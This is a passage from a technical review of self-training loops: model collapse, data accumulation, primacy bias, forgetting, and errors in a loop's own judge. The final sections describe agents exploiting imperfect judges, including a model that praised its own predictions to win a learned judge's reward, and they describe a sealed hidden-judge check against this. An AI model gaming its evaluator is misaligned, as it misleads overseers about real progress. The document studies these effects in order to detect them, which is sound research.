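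The simplest case is a model that consists of two numbers, a mean μ_k and a variance σ_k². Each round draws n samples from the normal distribution with these values, discards everything older, and refits:

μ_{k+1} = x̄ = (1/n) Σ x_i,  σ²_{k+1} = (1/n) Σ (x_i − x̄)².

The samples lie closer to their own average x̄ than to the mean μ_k that produced them, so the new variance tends to come out too small. The size of the error follows from the identity

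Σ (x_i − μ_k)² = Σ (x_i − x̄)² + n(x̄ − μ_k)².

The left side is nσ_k² on average and the last term is σ_k², which leaves

E[σ²_{k+1}] = (1 − 1/n) · σ_k².

If each round uses 100 samples, the model loses 1% of its variance per round, and about 37% remains after 100 rounds. When an agent imitates its own successes, the variety among equally successful methods shrinks by the same factor.

The other 63% is now variance in the position of the mean. Each x̄ differs from μ_k by a random error with variance σ_k²/n, and these errors add up. If many copies of the loop ran independently, their combined output would be as varied as the original, but each copy would produce a narrow range around a different point.

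Dividing by n − 1 instead of n keeps the average variance over many runs constant but does not prevent the collapse. A few runs grow very wide, while a typical run keeps only about 36% of its variance after 100 rounds. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, prove that for a fixed sample size the variance goes to zero with probability 1, and that the expected squared distance from the original distribution grows without limit. Ott shows that the variance vanishes exactly when the sum of 1/M_i over all rounds is infinite, where M_i is the number of samples in round i. Using 100 samples in the first round, 200 in the second and so on therefore only delays the loss. Ott also shows that rare extreme runs cause the infinite expected distance, since almost every run settles at a finite distance.

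Rare output disappears first. The original model produces values more than three standard deviations from the mean 0.27% of the time. Once the variance has fallen to 37% of its original value, with the mean unchanged, those values are nearly 4,000 times rarer, while values more than one original standard deviation from the mean are only about three times rarer.

Language models also lose rare forms before common ones. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, had two 7-billion-parameter models write 50,000 passages a round for ten rounds. They fine-tuned the original base model on each new set, so losses could carry over only through the data. They then sorted 50 grammatical constructions by frequency and tracked how evenly the text still used them, measured as entropy. In one of the models, the rarest quarter kept 32% of its entropy and the most common quarter kept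 88%. "Wringed" had replaced the irregular form "wrung" by the third round, but "went" survived to the end. Besides sampling error, the generation settings contributed to the losses by cutting off the least likely tokens at every step.

### The dispute of 2024

Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect on a language model with 125 million parameters. Each version wrote continuations of Wikipedia passages, and the next version trained on those continuations. Training on the real passages had lowered the model's perplexity, which falls as a model predicts real text better, from 115 to 34. Later versions lost part of this gain when the data included no real text, but only a little when each round included a random 10% of the real text. The team generated the continuations with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of sampling one, so variety probably fell faster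 than it would have from copying error alone.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues objected that most such studies throw away the old data each round. They trained small language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on children's stories, had each model write a new data set of the same size, and trained the next model from scratch. Error on held-out stories rose with every model size and sampling temperature they tried when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones.

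Accumulating data also means training on more text, so the team ran a control in which the data set grew at the same rate but contained only the latest model's stories. Performance still degraded, though more slowly. Accumulation was less effective for image models trained on faces. Error still rose, though much more slowly than with replacement, and details such as glasses disappeared from the generated faces.

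GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in these experiments. Keeping this fixed source in the data protected the later models even though no human had written it.

### Why accumulation bounds the error

Linear regression shows where the difference comes from. Suppose a true rule predicts y from d input variables, with random noise of variance σ². Ott's version of the loop starts from this rule. Each round draws T new inputs, labels them with the current rule plus fresh noise, and fits a new rule by least squares. Only the first round therefore uses real labels, and every later round uses labels generated by the model.

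Under replacement, the new rule is the old one plus an independent error. The next round treats the mistaken rule as the truth, so nothing pulls the fit back, and the expected squared prediction error after k rounds is

E_k = k · σ²d / (T − d − 1).

Under accumulation, the batch from round j makes up only 1/j of the data. Its noise moves the fit by about 1/j as much and adds about 1/j² as much squared error:

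E_k = σ²d · Σ_{j=1}^{k} 1 / ( j(jT − d − 1) ).

This sum approaches a finite limit. The table gives the error for d = 10, T = 100 and σ² = 1. In the middle row, each round discards the old data but generates as many new examples as accumulation would have stored, a case that Gerstgrasser and colleagues also discuss.

| Rule | 1 round | 10 rounds | 100 rounds | 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
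| Replace, same amount each round | 0.11 | 1.12 | 11.2 | 112 |
| Replace, growing amount | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Accumulate | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The last two rows use the same amount of data as each other in every round. With only new data, the error keeps growing like the logarithm of the number of rounds, so the old data stop the growth. Both formulas assume that the model can represent the true rule and that T is larger than d + 1.

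The Gaussian model behaves similarly. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, who compared the data rules in *Collapse or Thrive* (2025), found that under accumulation the expected variance levels off at a fraction

sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

of its starting value. For n = 100 this is 98%, however long the loop runs.

A moving window, such as AlphaGo Zero's, counts as replacement in this theory. Once the first batch has left the window, nothing in the data keeps the fit near its starting point, and a longer window only makes the random steps smaller. Keeping all the data and training on a random subset of fixed size takes the same training compute. In the Gaussian case, each version then has some extra error from its small subset, but the samples it adds are a shrinking share of all the stored data, so that error hardly accumulates. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates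 Model Collapse*, report that subsampling has also mitigated collapse in experiments.

### How much real data a loop needs

Accumulation keeps the error from growing, but without new real data it cannot reduce the error either. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, worked out how much new real data a loop needs for the error to disappear. In their Gaussian model, each round adds a batch to the store in which a share r_t is real and the rest comes from the current model. Training does not distinguish the two. The fit converges to the true distribution if and only if

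Σ_t r_t · n_t / N_{t+1} = ∞,

where n_t is the size of the batch and N_{t+1} the size of the store after adding it. Each term is the share of the store that is both new and real.

With equal batches, the terms shrink like r_t/t, so any constant share of real data is enough, even 1%. A share that falls like 1/ln t (about 11% at round 10,000) is also enough, but one that falls like 1/√t (1% at round 10,000) is not.

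However, convergence can be too slow to be useful. If more than half of each batch is real, the squared error of the mean falls in proportion to 1/N, as it would with real data alone. If a smaller constant share r is real, it falls in proportion to N^(−2r). Halving the squared error then takes 32 times as much data when 10% is real, and about 10¹⁵ times as much when 1% is real. With no new real data, the squared error stays between one and two times its initial value.

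Turgeman and Tirer also trained an image generator on a standard dataset of small images. Its quality rose above the starting level with every nonzero share of real data they tried, but never without real data. When the share was small, the improvement eventually stopped, which the theory does not predict.

Other assumptions lead to other conditions for preventing collapse. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) derives a threshold ratio of human to synthetic data above which the loop stays within a bounded region. In *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025), Barzilai and Shamir prove that accumulation prevents collapse for maximum-likelihood fitting under standard statistical assumptions. They also construct models that violate some of these assumptions and collapse arbitrarily fast, even though the original data remain in the training set.

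Self-training can help for a while. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) studies regression with more coefficients than examples. The first model learns from noisy data, and each later model learns from its predecessor's predictions on new inputs, with no new noise added. A model with too few examples cannot fully reproduce its predecessor, so each round removes part of the inherited noise but also part of the signal.

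Suppose there are twice as many coefficients as examples, the inputs vary 25 times as much in the direction that matters as in any other, and the noise has a variance of 4. For a signal of unit strength, the formulas of Wu, Yang and Sun give an error of 4.1 for the first model, 1.1 after three rounds and 3.1 after ten. Stopping after three rounds would be best. This benefit depends on the inputs varying much more in the direction that matters than in the others. When they vary equally in all directions, the error doesn't fall and then rise in this way.

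### What the environment corrects

*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) extends the theory to groups of models that train on one another's output. It finds that errors stay under control as long as every model receives information from a stable source, directly or through other models. An agent's environment can be such a source.

In the regression loop, the model labels its own examples, whereas an agent chooses what to try and the environment supplies the result. With true labels, the expected error in the regression loop would stay at 0.11 in every round, even if the model discarded all its old data. A network that learns to predict consequences from real outcomes therefore avoids the compounding error that causes model collapse.

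Two common practices weaken this protection. With bootstrapping, some of the labels are again the network's own estimates. When agents train in a generated world such as Genie 3, the outcomes are only as accurate as the model that generates them.

Even in a real environment, an agent can correct its errors only about actions it tries, which is why the passive Atari agents kept theirs. Keeping old data helps with actions the agent no longer tries, because records of past trials remain accurate as long as the environment does not change. This widens the data's coverage, which is a separate benefit from averaging out copying errors.

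The environment also provides no label for how often the agent should use each of several actions that work, such as the trips to the two wells. When the agent imitates its own successes, those proportions come from its policy, and random copying errors change them just as they change the Gaussian. Collapse theory therefore applies closely to the variety among successful actions, but much less to predictions of what actions do.

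### What a filter adds

A filter that only accepts or rejects answers still gives the model information it lacks. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, measure the value of such a filter in linear regression. A model fitted to real data generates answers with added random noise, a perfect verifier accepts those within a distance δ of the truth, and the model retrains on the accepted answers.

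A verifier's filter is more useful when the model's answers vary more. Suppose the true answer to a question is 12, the model's answers average 10, and the verifier accepts anything from 11 to 13. If the answers have a standard deviation of 4, the verifier accepts about one in six, and the accepted ones average 11.96. One round of training on them reduces the error of the average answer from 2 to 0.04. If the standard deviation is only 0.5, the verifier accepts about one in 44, nearly all of them just above 11, and the error falls only to about 0.8.

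In the full analysis, if the noise is large compared with δ, verification multiplies the squared error inherited from the first model by roughly (δ/σ̃)⁴, where σ̃ is the standard deviation of the noise. Repeated rounds then shrink that error geometrically. If the noise is small compared with the model's errors, the verifier mostly accepts answers to questions the model already gets right, so training on those answers teaches the model little. A stricter verifier also accepts fewer answers, which can make it worse than a looser one when training updates only some of the model's parameters.

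The amount of information a filter provides also depends on how often the agent succeeds. If a fraction s̄ of attempts pass, keeping only the successes changes the distribution of attempts by a KL divergence of at most log₂(1/s̄) bits, which is 4.3 bits when 5% pass and 0.07 bits when 95% do. A filter can therefore guide a weak agent strongly, but once nearly every attempt passes, the loop recycles nearly all its output.

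Guo and colleagues separated the effect of selecting passages by quality from the effect of discarding some. They measured how consistently similar meanings took similar grammatical forms, on a scale where human text scored 0.43. The first model scored 0.41. Without filtering, the score rose to 0.47 after three rounds and fell to 0.31 after ten. Discarding a random 30% of the passages each round made almost no difference, with a final score of 0.33. Keeping the 70% that did best on comprehension and summarisation tests gave a final score of 0.48. A larger language model produced the test scores, so this filter brought in knowledge from outside the loop.

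The filter protected only some properties of the text. Irregular verb forms still declined by 15% with the filter, probably because the tests did not directly reward them. Without it, they declined by 43%.

A filter can also cause collapse. Qiao and colleagues analyse one that keeps the samples closest to a fixed target, as a hospital might do when checking synthetic records against its own few patients. If the model is Gaussian and starts close enough to the target for selection to pull it in, its variance goes to zero even if the loop accumulates all its data.

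Variance falls quickly at first and then more slowly. Suppose the target is the mean, and each round keeps the half of the new samples nearest to it. Those samples have 14% of the variance of the distribution they came from. After one real batch and 100 selected ones, about 2% of the original variance remains, compared with 98% under accumulation without selection. A judge that scores attempts by their resemblance to one example pulls towards a single target in this way, but a test that accepts every working solution equally does not.

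### When the oldest data come from a weak policy

Accumulation works in the collapse theorems because the first batch comes from the distribution the model is supposed to learn, but an agent's first batch usually comes from a poor policy. Without a filter, accumulation would keep the agent close to that policy. The bug-fixing agent that begins by guessing in 70% of its attempts would keep guessing in roughly 70%, and the theorem's error bound would guarantee only that it stays about as bad as it started.

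*Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) gives a formula for the cost of keeping data from a wrong source. If a fixed share p of the examples follows a rule that differs from the true one by δ, the squared error levels off at about

p² · ‖δ‖²,

however much data the loop adds. With 20% of the data from the wrong source, the floor is 4% of the squared error that source would cause alone. This differs from Turgeman and Tirer's setting, where the synthetic data improve along with the model. The formula assumes linear regression and a constant share p, whereas the share of any one old batch shrinks as an accumulating store grows.

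A success filter removes the failures from the old data, but the remaining successes still reflect which methods the weak policy preferred. Keeping these successes is worthwhile when an early version did something better than its successors, as earlier Llama 2 chat models did with rhyming poems. It is also safer when the loop begins with good demonstrations, because the oldest data are then closer to the behaviour the developers want.

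AlphaGo Zero had no such demonstrations, and its moving window would have led to collapse if the network had only copied its own output. It kept improving because the rules of Go gave a true result for every game and the tree search found better moves than the network would have chosen alone.

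## How early experience keeps its hold on later policies

Early rounds can shape later policies through the network's weights and the stored successes, even after better data arrive. Developers need to know which of the two is limiting an agent, because resetting the network leaves the stored successes in place, and changing the stored data doesn't reset the weights.

### Good data that the network cannot use

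In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) used the term "primacy bias" for a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that damages later learning. They demonstrated it with a simulated four-legged robot learning to run. The learning algorithm, SAC, normally makes one update for each step the robot takes. In an altered run, the agent took 100 steps, made 100,000 updates on them, and then trained as usual. Almost a million steps later, it still had not recovered. The standard agent also made close to a million updates, so the number of updates alone cannot explain the result. The altered run differed in making so many of its updates on so little data.

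That training setup is unrealistic, but an agent that made nine updates per step also performed poorly. The researchers then gave that agent's replay buffer to a new agent with the same design and random starting weights. The new agent learned quickly and came close to the best possible performance. The failed agent had therefore collected adequate data, and its network was the problem.

Replay can add to the problem by using early data more often. Suppose an agent keeps every step and, after each new one, draws B stored steps at random for training. By time T, the expected number of draws of the step stored at time i is

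Σ_{t=i}^{T} B/t ≈ B · ln(T/i).

In a run of one million steps, training uses the data from step 1,000 about 6.9B times and the data from step 500,000 about 0.69B times, where B is the batch size. Making more updates per step multiplies both figures, and the extra updates begin at the start of the run, when the buffer holds very little data.

To remedy this, Nikishin and colleagues give the last layers of the network new random weights at regular intervals and keep the buffer. The table shows the average of the middle half of the scores on each set of tasks. The Atari and robot scores use different scales.

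| Agent and tasks | Layers reset | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games | last of 5 | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC, simulated robots | all | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, simulated robots seen as images | last 3 of 7 | 569 | 762 |

The 95% intervals for SAC overlap, while those for the other two agents do not. Resets helped most when the agent reused its data heavily. With 32 updates per step, they more than doubled SAC's performance. On a task that SAC already learned well, performance was poor for only a few thousand steps after a reset. Emptying the buffer as well was very harmful, so even agents that needed a new network benefited from their old experience.

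### Primacy bias, loss of plasticity and forgetting

Loss of plasticity is a decline in a network's ability to learn from new data of any kind, for instance because many of its units have stopped responding. Long training can cause it even if the early data were not unusual. Primacy bias is the harm from fitting early data too closely. Nikishin and colleagues stress that this harm can compound in reinforcement learning, since an agent that learns badly also collects worse data. Resets can relieve both problems, so an improvement after a reset does not show which one the network had. A better test is to change the early data while keeping the number of updates the same.

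In catastrophic forgetting, the opposite of primacy bias, new training destroys an older skill. Suppose a robot practises opening doors and then drawers. If it stays poor at drawers, although a new network could learn them from the same data, its earlier training is hindering it. If it masters drawers but can no longer open doors, it has forgotten. Fixing one problem can worsen the other, because keeping the weights close to their old values preserves its skill with doors but also makes old habits harder to change.

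### Evidence from language models

Extreme early training can do the same damage to language models. In *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with direct preference optimisation. When they first trained it on one small batch 200 times, its performance in mathematics did not recover, even after standard training on all the remaining data.

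Their method, LoRR, trains on each batch several times and resets part of the network in between:

θ ← αθ + (1 − α)θ_init.

Here θ_init is the model before this training, so the reset removes some of what the model has learned in this training but leaves its pretraining in place. Without a reset (α = 1), accuracy was 41.7% on school mathematics and 36.1% on competition problems. With α = 0.5 it was 43.0% and 37.9%, and with a full return to the initial weights (α = 0) it was 38.3% and 35.3%. LoRR resets only one type of layer. Resetting every layer gave 37.8% on school mathematics, which is lower than with no reset. For this model, resets improved accuracy by less than two points, much less than they helped game and robot agents.

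For a language model, the longest early experience is pretraining. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, study whether pretraining limits what reinforcement learning can add. They began with a small network that classifies handwritten digits, where they could control the pretraining data. In that data, the most common digit appeared about 16 times as often as the rarest. Reinforcement learning eventually reduced the share of images the pretrained network could classify correctly within several attempts, whichever digits the new training emphasised, but the same training did not cause this decline when it started from random weights. The more uneven the pretraining data, the longer the network took to learn the rare digits.

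In published language models, Nguyen and colleagues tested how far reinforcement learning had changed the network's internal features. If the features barely change, a straight-line approximation around the base model should predict the trained model's output:

z_θ(x) ≈ z_{θ₀}(x) + ∇z_{θ₀}(x) · (θ − θ₀),

where z stands for the logits and θ₀ for the base model's weights. The KL divergence between the trained model and this approximation was between 0.04 and 0.13 for four models trained with reinforcement learning, compared with 12.7 and 17.9 for two models that had learned by imitating supplied answers. The models differed in their data and probably in how long they had trained, so the gap may not be due to the learning method alone.

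Nguyen and colleagues also point out that reinforcement learning left many individual weights unchanged. This is weaker evidence, because Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, traced the same pattern in their own models to a low-precision number format that rounds small changes away. When they used a more precise format, the pattern disappeared and performance stayed the same.

In their most informative experiment, Nguyen and colleagues separated easy training problems from hard ones. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on different parts of a mathematics data set and measured pass@128, as a percentage, on three sets of test problems.

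| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 |
| All | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 |
| Easy only | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 |
| Hard only | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 |

Rewards on the hard problems rose very little during training, but only this version kept roughly the base model's range. When the team extended training on hard problems from 512 to 2,048 steps, overall pass@128 fell, but it rose steadily on the test problems that the base model had never solved. The model was learning to solve new problems while forgetting how to solve easier ones. A falling pass@k can therefore hide new abilities, which complicates the earlier evidence that reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more likely.

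The lasting effect of early training may also depend on model size. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) reports that, in models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters, long early training on one kind of data can impair later learning of another, especially in smaller models. Larger models appear to have enough spare capacity to learn the later material with different units.

### Why fresh data disturb older skills less

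Shenfeld and colleagues compared GRPO with imitation of supplied answers on mathematics, science questions, tool use and a robot task, and measured forgetting with unrelated tests. At equal performance on the new task, GRPO left older skills almost intact, while imitation often damaged them badly.

In experiments, the amount of forgetting followed KL(π₀‖π), the distance between the base model π₀ and the trained model π, measured on the new task. A curve based on this distance accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in language models.

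Fresh data keep this distance small because they contain only answers that the model already gives. Suppose a network sees an even digit and may answer with any even number. It currently says "4" 60% of the time, "8" 20% of the time, and an odd number otherwise. Keeping only its correct answers gives 75% "4" and 25% "8". Of all distributions q that are always correct, this one is closest to the current policy p:

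q = argmin KL(q‖p), subject to E_q[R] = 1.

The divergence is ln(1/0.8), or 0.22. A teacher who labels every even digit "8" also gives only correct answers, but the divergence is then ln(1/0.2), or 1.61. The derivation uses KL(π‖π₀) rather than KL(π₀‖π), although both predicted forgetting well in the image experiment.

Imitation is not harmful in itself. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model to imitate correct labels that were as close as possible to the base model, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. On the science questions, training only on the model's own fresh correct answers preserved older skills about as well as GRPO. This is reassuring for loops that imitate their successes, if those successes come from the current policy.

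Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, had models of up to 8 billion parameters generate answers once, then trained them on the correct ones for two passes. For a similar gain on the target task, this caused much more forgetting than GRPO. Generating new answers before each pass reduced the forgetting substantially. A likely reason is that the stored answers match the model's own output only at the start, so further training moves the model towards a fixed set of texts. GRPO usually did about as well without a KL penalty as with one, so the penalty was not the main reason it caused less forgetting.

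The advantage also depends on how the model represents old and new skills. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with bell curves. If a single curve must move from the old skill to the new one, the reinforcement-learning objective loses slightly more overlap with the old skill than imitation does for the same gain (0.70 against 0.64). If each skill has its own curve, reinforcement learning moves the new one and leaves the old one largely intact, while imitation loses 0.12.

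A policy trained on fresh data can still forget, as the long run on hard mathematics problems showed. Shenfeld and colleagues did not study loops that collect new attempts but also replay old ones, so their result doesn't show how much replay such a loop can use before older skills degrade.

### Continuing or starting again

*ReGuide* (Lin, Shakkottai and colleagues, 2026) used simulated robot arms to compare continuing from the latest weights with starting again, as STaR does. Its policies first trained on 10 to 80 demonstrations, depending on the task. During later attempts, a learned model of the robot's dynamics steered the arm back when it strayed from familiar states but could still recover. *ReGuide* added the successful attempts to the demonstrations, then either fine-tuned the existing policy or trained a new one from scratch. The table shows success rates in per cent.

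| Task | Starting policy | Fine-tuned, 1 round | Fine-tuned, 2 rounds | Retrained | Retrained, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can | 49.2 | 60.1 | 62.4 | 67.6 | 72.3 |
| Square | 56.3 | 65.9 | 71.2 | 71.4 | 73.4 |
| Transport | 46.6 | 64.6 | 69.5 | 68.2 | 70.6 |
| Tool Hang | 3.1 | 15.9 | 24.0 | 16.6 | 23.3 |

On the first three tasks, retraining beat one round of fine-tuning by 3.6 to 7.6 points with the same number of added attempts. On Tool Hang, the difference was within the measurement error. The gains on the first three tasks are consistent with the weak policy's weights holding back later learning, but they do not prove it, because retraining also involved many more updates.

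Retraining from scratch was less beneficial once the policy was better. From the retrained Can policy, fine-tuning on eight new attempts reached 72.1% and another full retraining reached 68.8%. With fifteen attempts, fine-tuning reached 69.2% and full retraining 70.9%. Lin and colleagues consider the methods equivalent here and prefer fine-tuning because it takes far less compute. The gaps are larger than the reported error, but that error covers only repeated tests of one trained policy, not the variation between training runs.

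Limited time also seems to lead AI agents that train other models to build on earlier versions. In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave such agents ten hours to improve small language models. The agents continued from the best version so far 322 times and went back to the base model 133 times. Yu and colleagues attribute this preference to the time limit, since continuing is a much faster way to test an idea.

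Restarting also depends more on the stored data, because a new policy needs examples of skills that a continued policy can retain in its weights without them. This may be why the Llama 2 chat models, which restarted each round, became worse at rhyming. Restarting therefore works best when the stored data cover every skill the agent should keep. Restarting removes the influence of the old weights, but the new policy still learns from attempts the old policy generated.

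### Early successes that steer later attempts

The influence of stored data is easiest to see in an agent whose weights never change. *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian, 2025) describes one built on the language model GPT-4o-mini. Before each decision, the agent retrieves the most similar stored attempts and adds them to its prompt as examples. The database starts with 4 to 18 human examples, depending on the task, and the agent adds each of its successful attempts at a training task.

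On ALFWorld's text-based household tasks, success rose from 73% to 89%. The original agent would have needed two or three attempts per task to do as well. Most of the improvement came from the first quarter of the training tasks. As the database of examples grows, the agent retrieves each new one less often, so later successes have less influence.

Sarukkai and colleagues ran the same procedure five times on the same tasks and got noticeably different results. Random variation in the model's output produced different early successes, which served as examples for later attempts and led to more successes of the same kind. Some stored successes also contained poor decisions that were harmless at the time but caused failures when the agent repeated them elsewhere.

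A simple model shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose two methods always work, the database starts with one success from each, and every new attempt copies a randomly chosen success and is added to the database. Each method's share eventually settles, but it is equally likely to end up anywhere between 0% and 100%. In one run out of five, a single method ends up with more than 90%. Starting with ten successes from each method makes the outcome more predictable, and the final shares typically differ from an even split by 11 percentage points. Unlike a loop that replaces its data, this one rarely loses a method altogether, but the early imbalance becomes permanent because one new success among a thousand hardly changes the shares.

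A better method can overcome a poor start, but slowly. Suppose the database holds nine successes with method A, which works 50% of the time, and one with method B, which works 90% of the time. Ignoring chance, their numbers follow

n_A = 9 · n_B^{5/9}.

Method B catches up with method A only when each has about 140 successes. By the time method B has 1,000, method A has about 420.

Sarukkai and colleagues tried two ways of improving what the agent inherits. One grows five databases in parallel and, each time the number of attempted tasks doubles, replaces the worst with a copy of the best. They selected whole databases because one early example can influence many later ones, and because the value of a collection depends on how well its examples complement each other. The other method scores each example τ by how often the agent succeeded after retrieving it:

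Q(τ) = Σ_i o_i f_i / Σ_i f_i.

Here f_i is the number of times the agent retrieved the example during task i, and o_i is 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if not. An example that the agent retrieved six times during a success and twice during a failure scores 0.75. For each training task, the final database keeps only the successful attempt with the highest score. The table gives success rates in per cent, including those for writing database queries (InterCode-SQL) and combining elements to make new ones (Wordcraft).

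| Examples in the database | ALFWorld | InterCode-SQL | Wordcraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human examples only | 73 | 75 | 55 |
| All successes added | 89 | 79 | 64 |
| Selecting databases | 91 | 78 | 64 |
| Selecting single examples | 90 | 81 | 72 |
| Both | 93 | 82 | 69 |

Selecting whole databases raised the final score only on ALFWorld, by two points. Selecting single examples helped more on the other two tasks. The score Q could favour examples that the agent happens to retrieve for easy tasks, but comparing only successes on the same training task reduces this risk. Databases built from the highest-scoring examples beat those built from the lowest-scoring ones on ALFWorld and Wordcraft, so the choice among successful attempts affects later performance.

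### Telling useful inheritance from lock-in

An early method that survives into later rounds may be the best one available. Lock-in occurs when a better method exists but the agent no longer tries it, or tries it and cannot learn from the result. The success rate alone does not show whether an agent is locked in, because a locked-in agent can have a high and stable score.

Researchers can test whether the old network is the problem by training a new one on the stored data, as Nikishin and colleagues did. If the new network does much better, the data contained what the agent needed, and resetting or retraining should help. If it does no better, the data may lack examples of a better method, but the task may also be too hard or the learning rule unsuitable.

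Developers can detect lock-in that comes from the data by running the loop several times from the same starting point. If the runs settle on different methods and some perform much worse, chance events early on probably decided the outcome. Developers can check this by swapping the databases between runs. If the agent's weights are the same in every run, as in Sarukkai and colleagues' work, any lasting difference in performance must come from the stored examples.

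If all the runs settle on the same method, they may all have missed the same better one, so developers can require the agent to use a neglected method on a sample of tasks. For the bug-fixing agent that usually guesses, 20 attempts at reproducing the bug first would yield about 18 successes, compared with about 4 from guessing. The trial would also give the next round examples of the neglected method, which the agent's own choices had not supplied. A poor result is weaker evidence than a good one, however, because a method that needs practice may do badly in such a short trial.

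## Mistakes let in by the loop's own judge

An agent that copies its stored successes inherits the mistakes of the judge that labelled them. The judge may reject attempts that worked, which wastes good examples, or accept attempts that failed, which gives the next version failures to imitate.

### Why weak policies get the worst data

Suppose a policy succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts, and the judge accepts a fraction t of the successes and a fraction f of the failures. The share of accepted attempts that are correct, called the precision, is

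pt / ( pt + (1 − p)f ).

If a judge accepts 95% of successful attempts (t = 95%) and 5% of failed ones (f = 5%), and the policy succeeds half the time, 95% of the accepted attempts are correct. If the policy succeeds only 5% of the time, 1,000 attempts contain 50 successes and 950 failures. The judge accepts about 47 of each, so half the training data is wrong. With the same judge, the training data is therefore worst in the earliest rounds, when the policy is weakest.

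The odds that an attempt succeeded are p/(1 − p) among all attempts, and t/f times that among the attempts the judge accepts. In this example, t/f is 19. For a policy that succeeds 5% of the time to produce accepted data that is 95% correct, t/f would have to be 361. With t at 95%, the judge could accept only about one failure in 380.

A stricter judge helps only if f, the share of failures it accepts, falls proportionally more than t, the share of successes it accepts. Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured both rates in *Keep or Roll Back?*, using recorded attempts by simulated robot arms. A small classifier accepted nearly all successes and 11% of failures. A much larger vision-language model accepted only 8% of failures, but also only 69% of successes. If a policy succeeded 5% of the time, less than a third of the attempts accepted by either judge would be successes.

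### Random errors and errors that a policy can exploit

Whether early mistakes compound depends on which failures the judge accepts. Suppose first that it accepts 95% of successes and a random 5% of failures, and that training reproduces the accepted attempts exactly. Each round then multiplies the odds of success by 19, so a policy that starts at a 5% success rate reaches 50%, then 95%, then 99.7%. Half the attempts in the first training set are failures, but the policy that produced that set failed 95% of the time.

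Now suppose that 1% of the initial attempts are failures that look like successes, and that the judge accepts all of these but only 4% of other failures. Overall, it still accepts 5% of the initial failures, so its average error rates are the same as before. The reweighting rule for imitating successes applies here too, with the judge's acceptance rate in place of the success rate. It gives these percentages:

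| Policy | Real successes | Look-alike failures | Attempts the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| After 1 round | 50 | 11 | 60 |
| After 2 rounds | 80 | 18 | 93 |
| After 3 rounds | 81 | 19 | 96 |
| After 10 rounds | 75 | 25 | 96 |
| After 50 rounds | 28 | 72 | 99 |

The real success rate peaks after three rounds and then falls, while the judge's acceptance rate keeps rising. The judge accepts every look-alike failure but rejects 5% of real successes, so filtering increases the share of look-alike failures. The agent can exploit the judge in this way without planning to. If the loop also retrains the judge on the judge's own labels, the accepted failures become examples of success for the next judge.

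The same distinction matters in reinforcement learning. Suppose a judge gives the wrong reward with probability ε, independently for each attempt. An attempt with true reward r then has an expected reward of

ε + (1 − 2ε) r.

Subtracting the group's average during training removes the constant ε and leaves (1 − 2ε) times the correct update. With 30% of the rewards wrong, the expected update points in the right direction but is 40% of its correct size.

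Independent errors in the rewards cancel across many problems, but errors that follow a common rule push the model the same way on every problem. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) confirmed this in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* by computing updates for a language model on mathematics problems. Reversing up to 30% of the rewards at random left the direction of the updates intact. Reversing the same share by a common rule, targeting the longest correct and shortest incorrect solutions, destroyed it. A learned reward model also did measurably worse than true rewards, because it favoured certain kinds of response on every problem.

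*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model trained to predict what an agent's environment would return. The model learned to raise its score from a learned judge by praising its own predictions. As one remedy, the developers based part of the reward on a rule-based correctness check, which such praise cannot influence.

### SealedLoop: testing progress with a hidden judge

In many loops, including SIMA 2's run on a fixed list of tasks, the same judge scores the training data and measures whether the new policy is better than the old one. Huang and colleagues surveyed 56 self-improvement loops in robotics and driving and found none with both a complete round-by-round curve and a measured case of the policy exploiting its judge.

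Their framework, SealedLoop, adds a second judge whose data and parameters stay hidden from the training process. Each round has four steps:

1. Fix the sealed judge and the rule that will draw its test conditions.
2. Train a new policy using only the loop's own judge.
3. Run the old and new policies under the same sealed conditions, and keep the new one only if a statistical test confirms that it is better.
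4. Record both judges' scores, but tell the training process only whether the new policy was kept.

Let Δ̂ be the gain that the loop's judge reports, Δ_in the true gain on the loop's own data, and Δ the gain under the sealed conditions. The difference between the reported and sealed gains has two parts:

Δ̂ − Δ = (Δ̂ − Δ_in) + (Δ_in − Δ).

The judge error is the gain measured by the judge minus the true gain on the loop's tasks. The transfer gap is that true gain minus the gain on new tasks. Suppose the judge's scores rise by 10 points, but the true gain is 6 on the loop's tasks and 1 on new tasks. The judge error is then 4 points and the transfer gap is 5. A perfect judge would remove the judge error but not the transfer gap.

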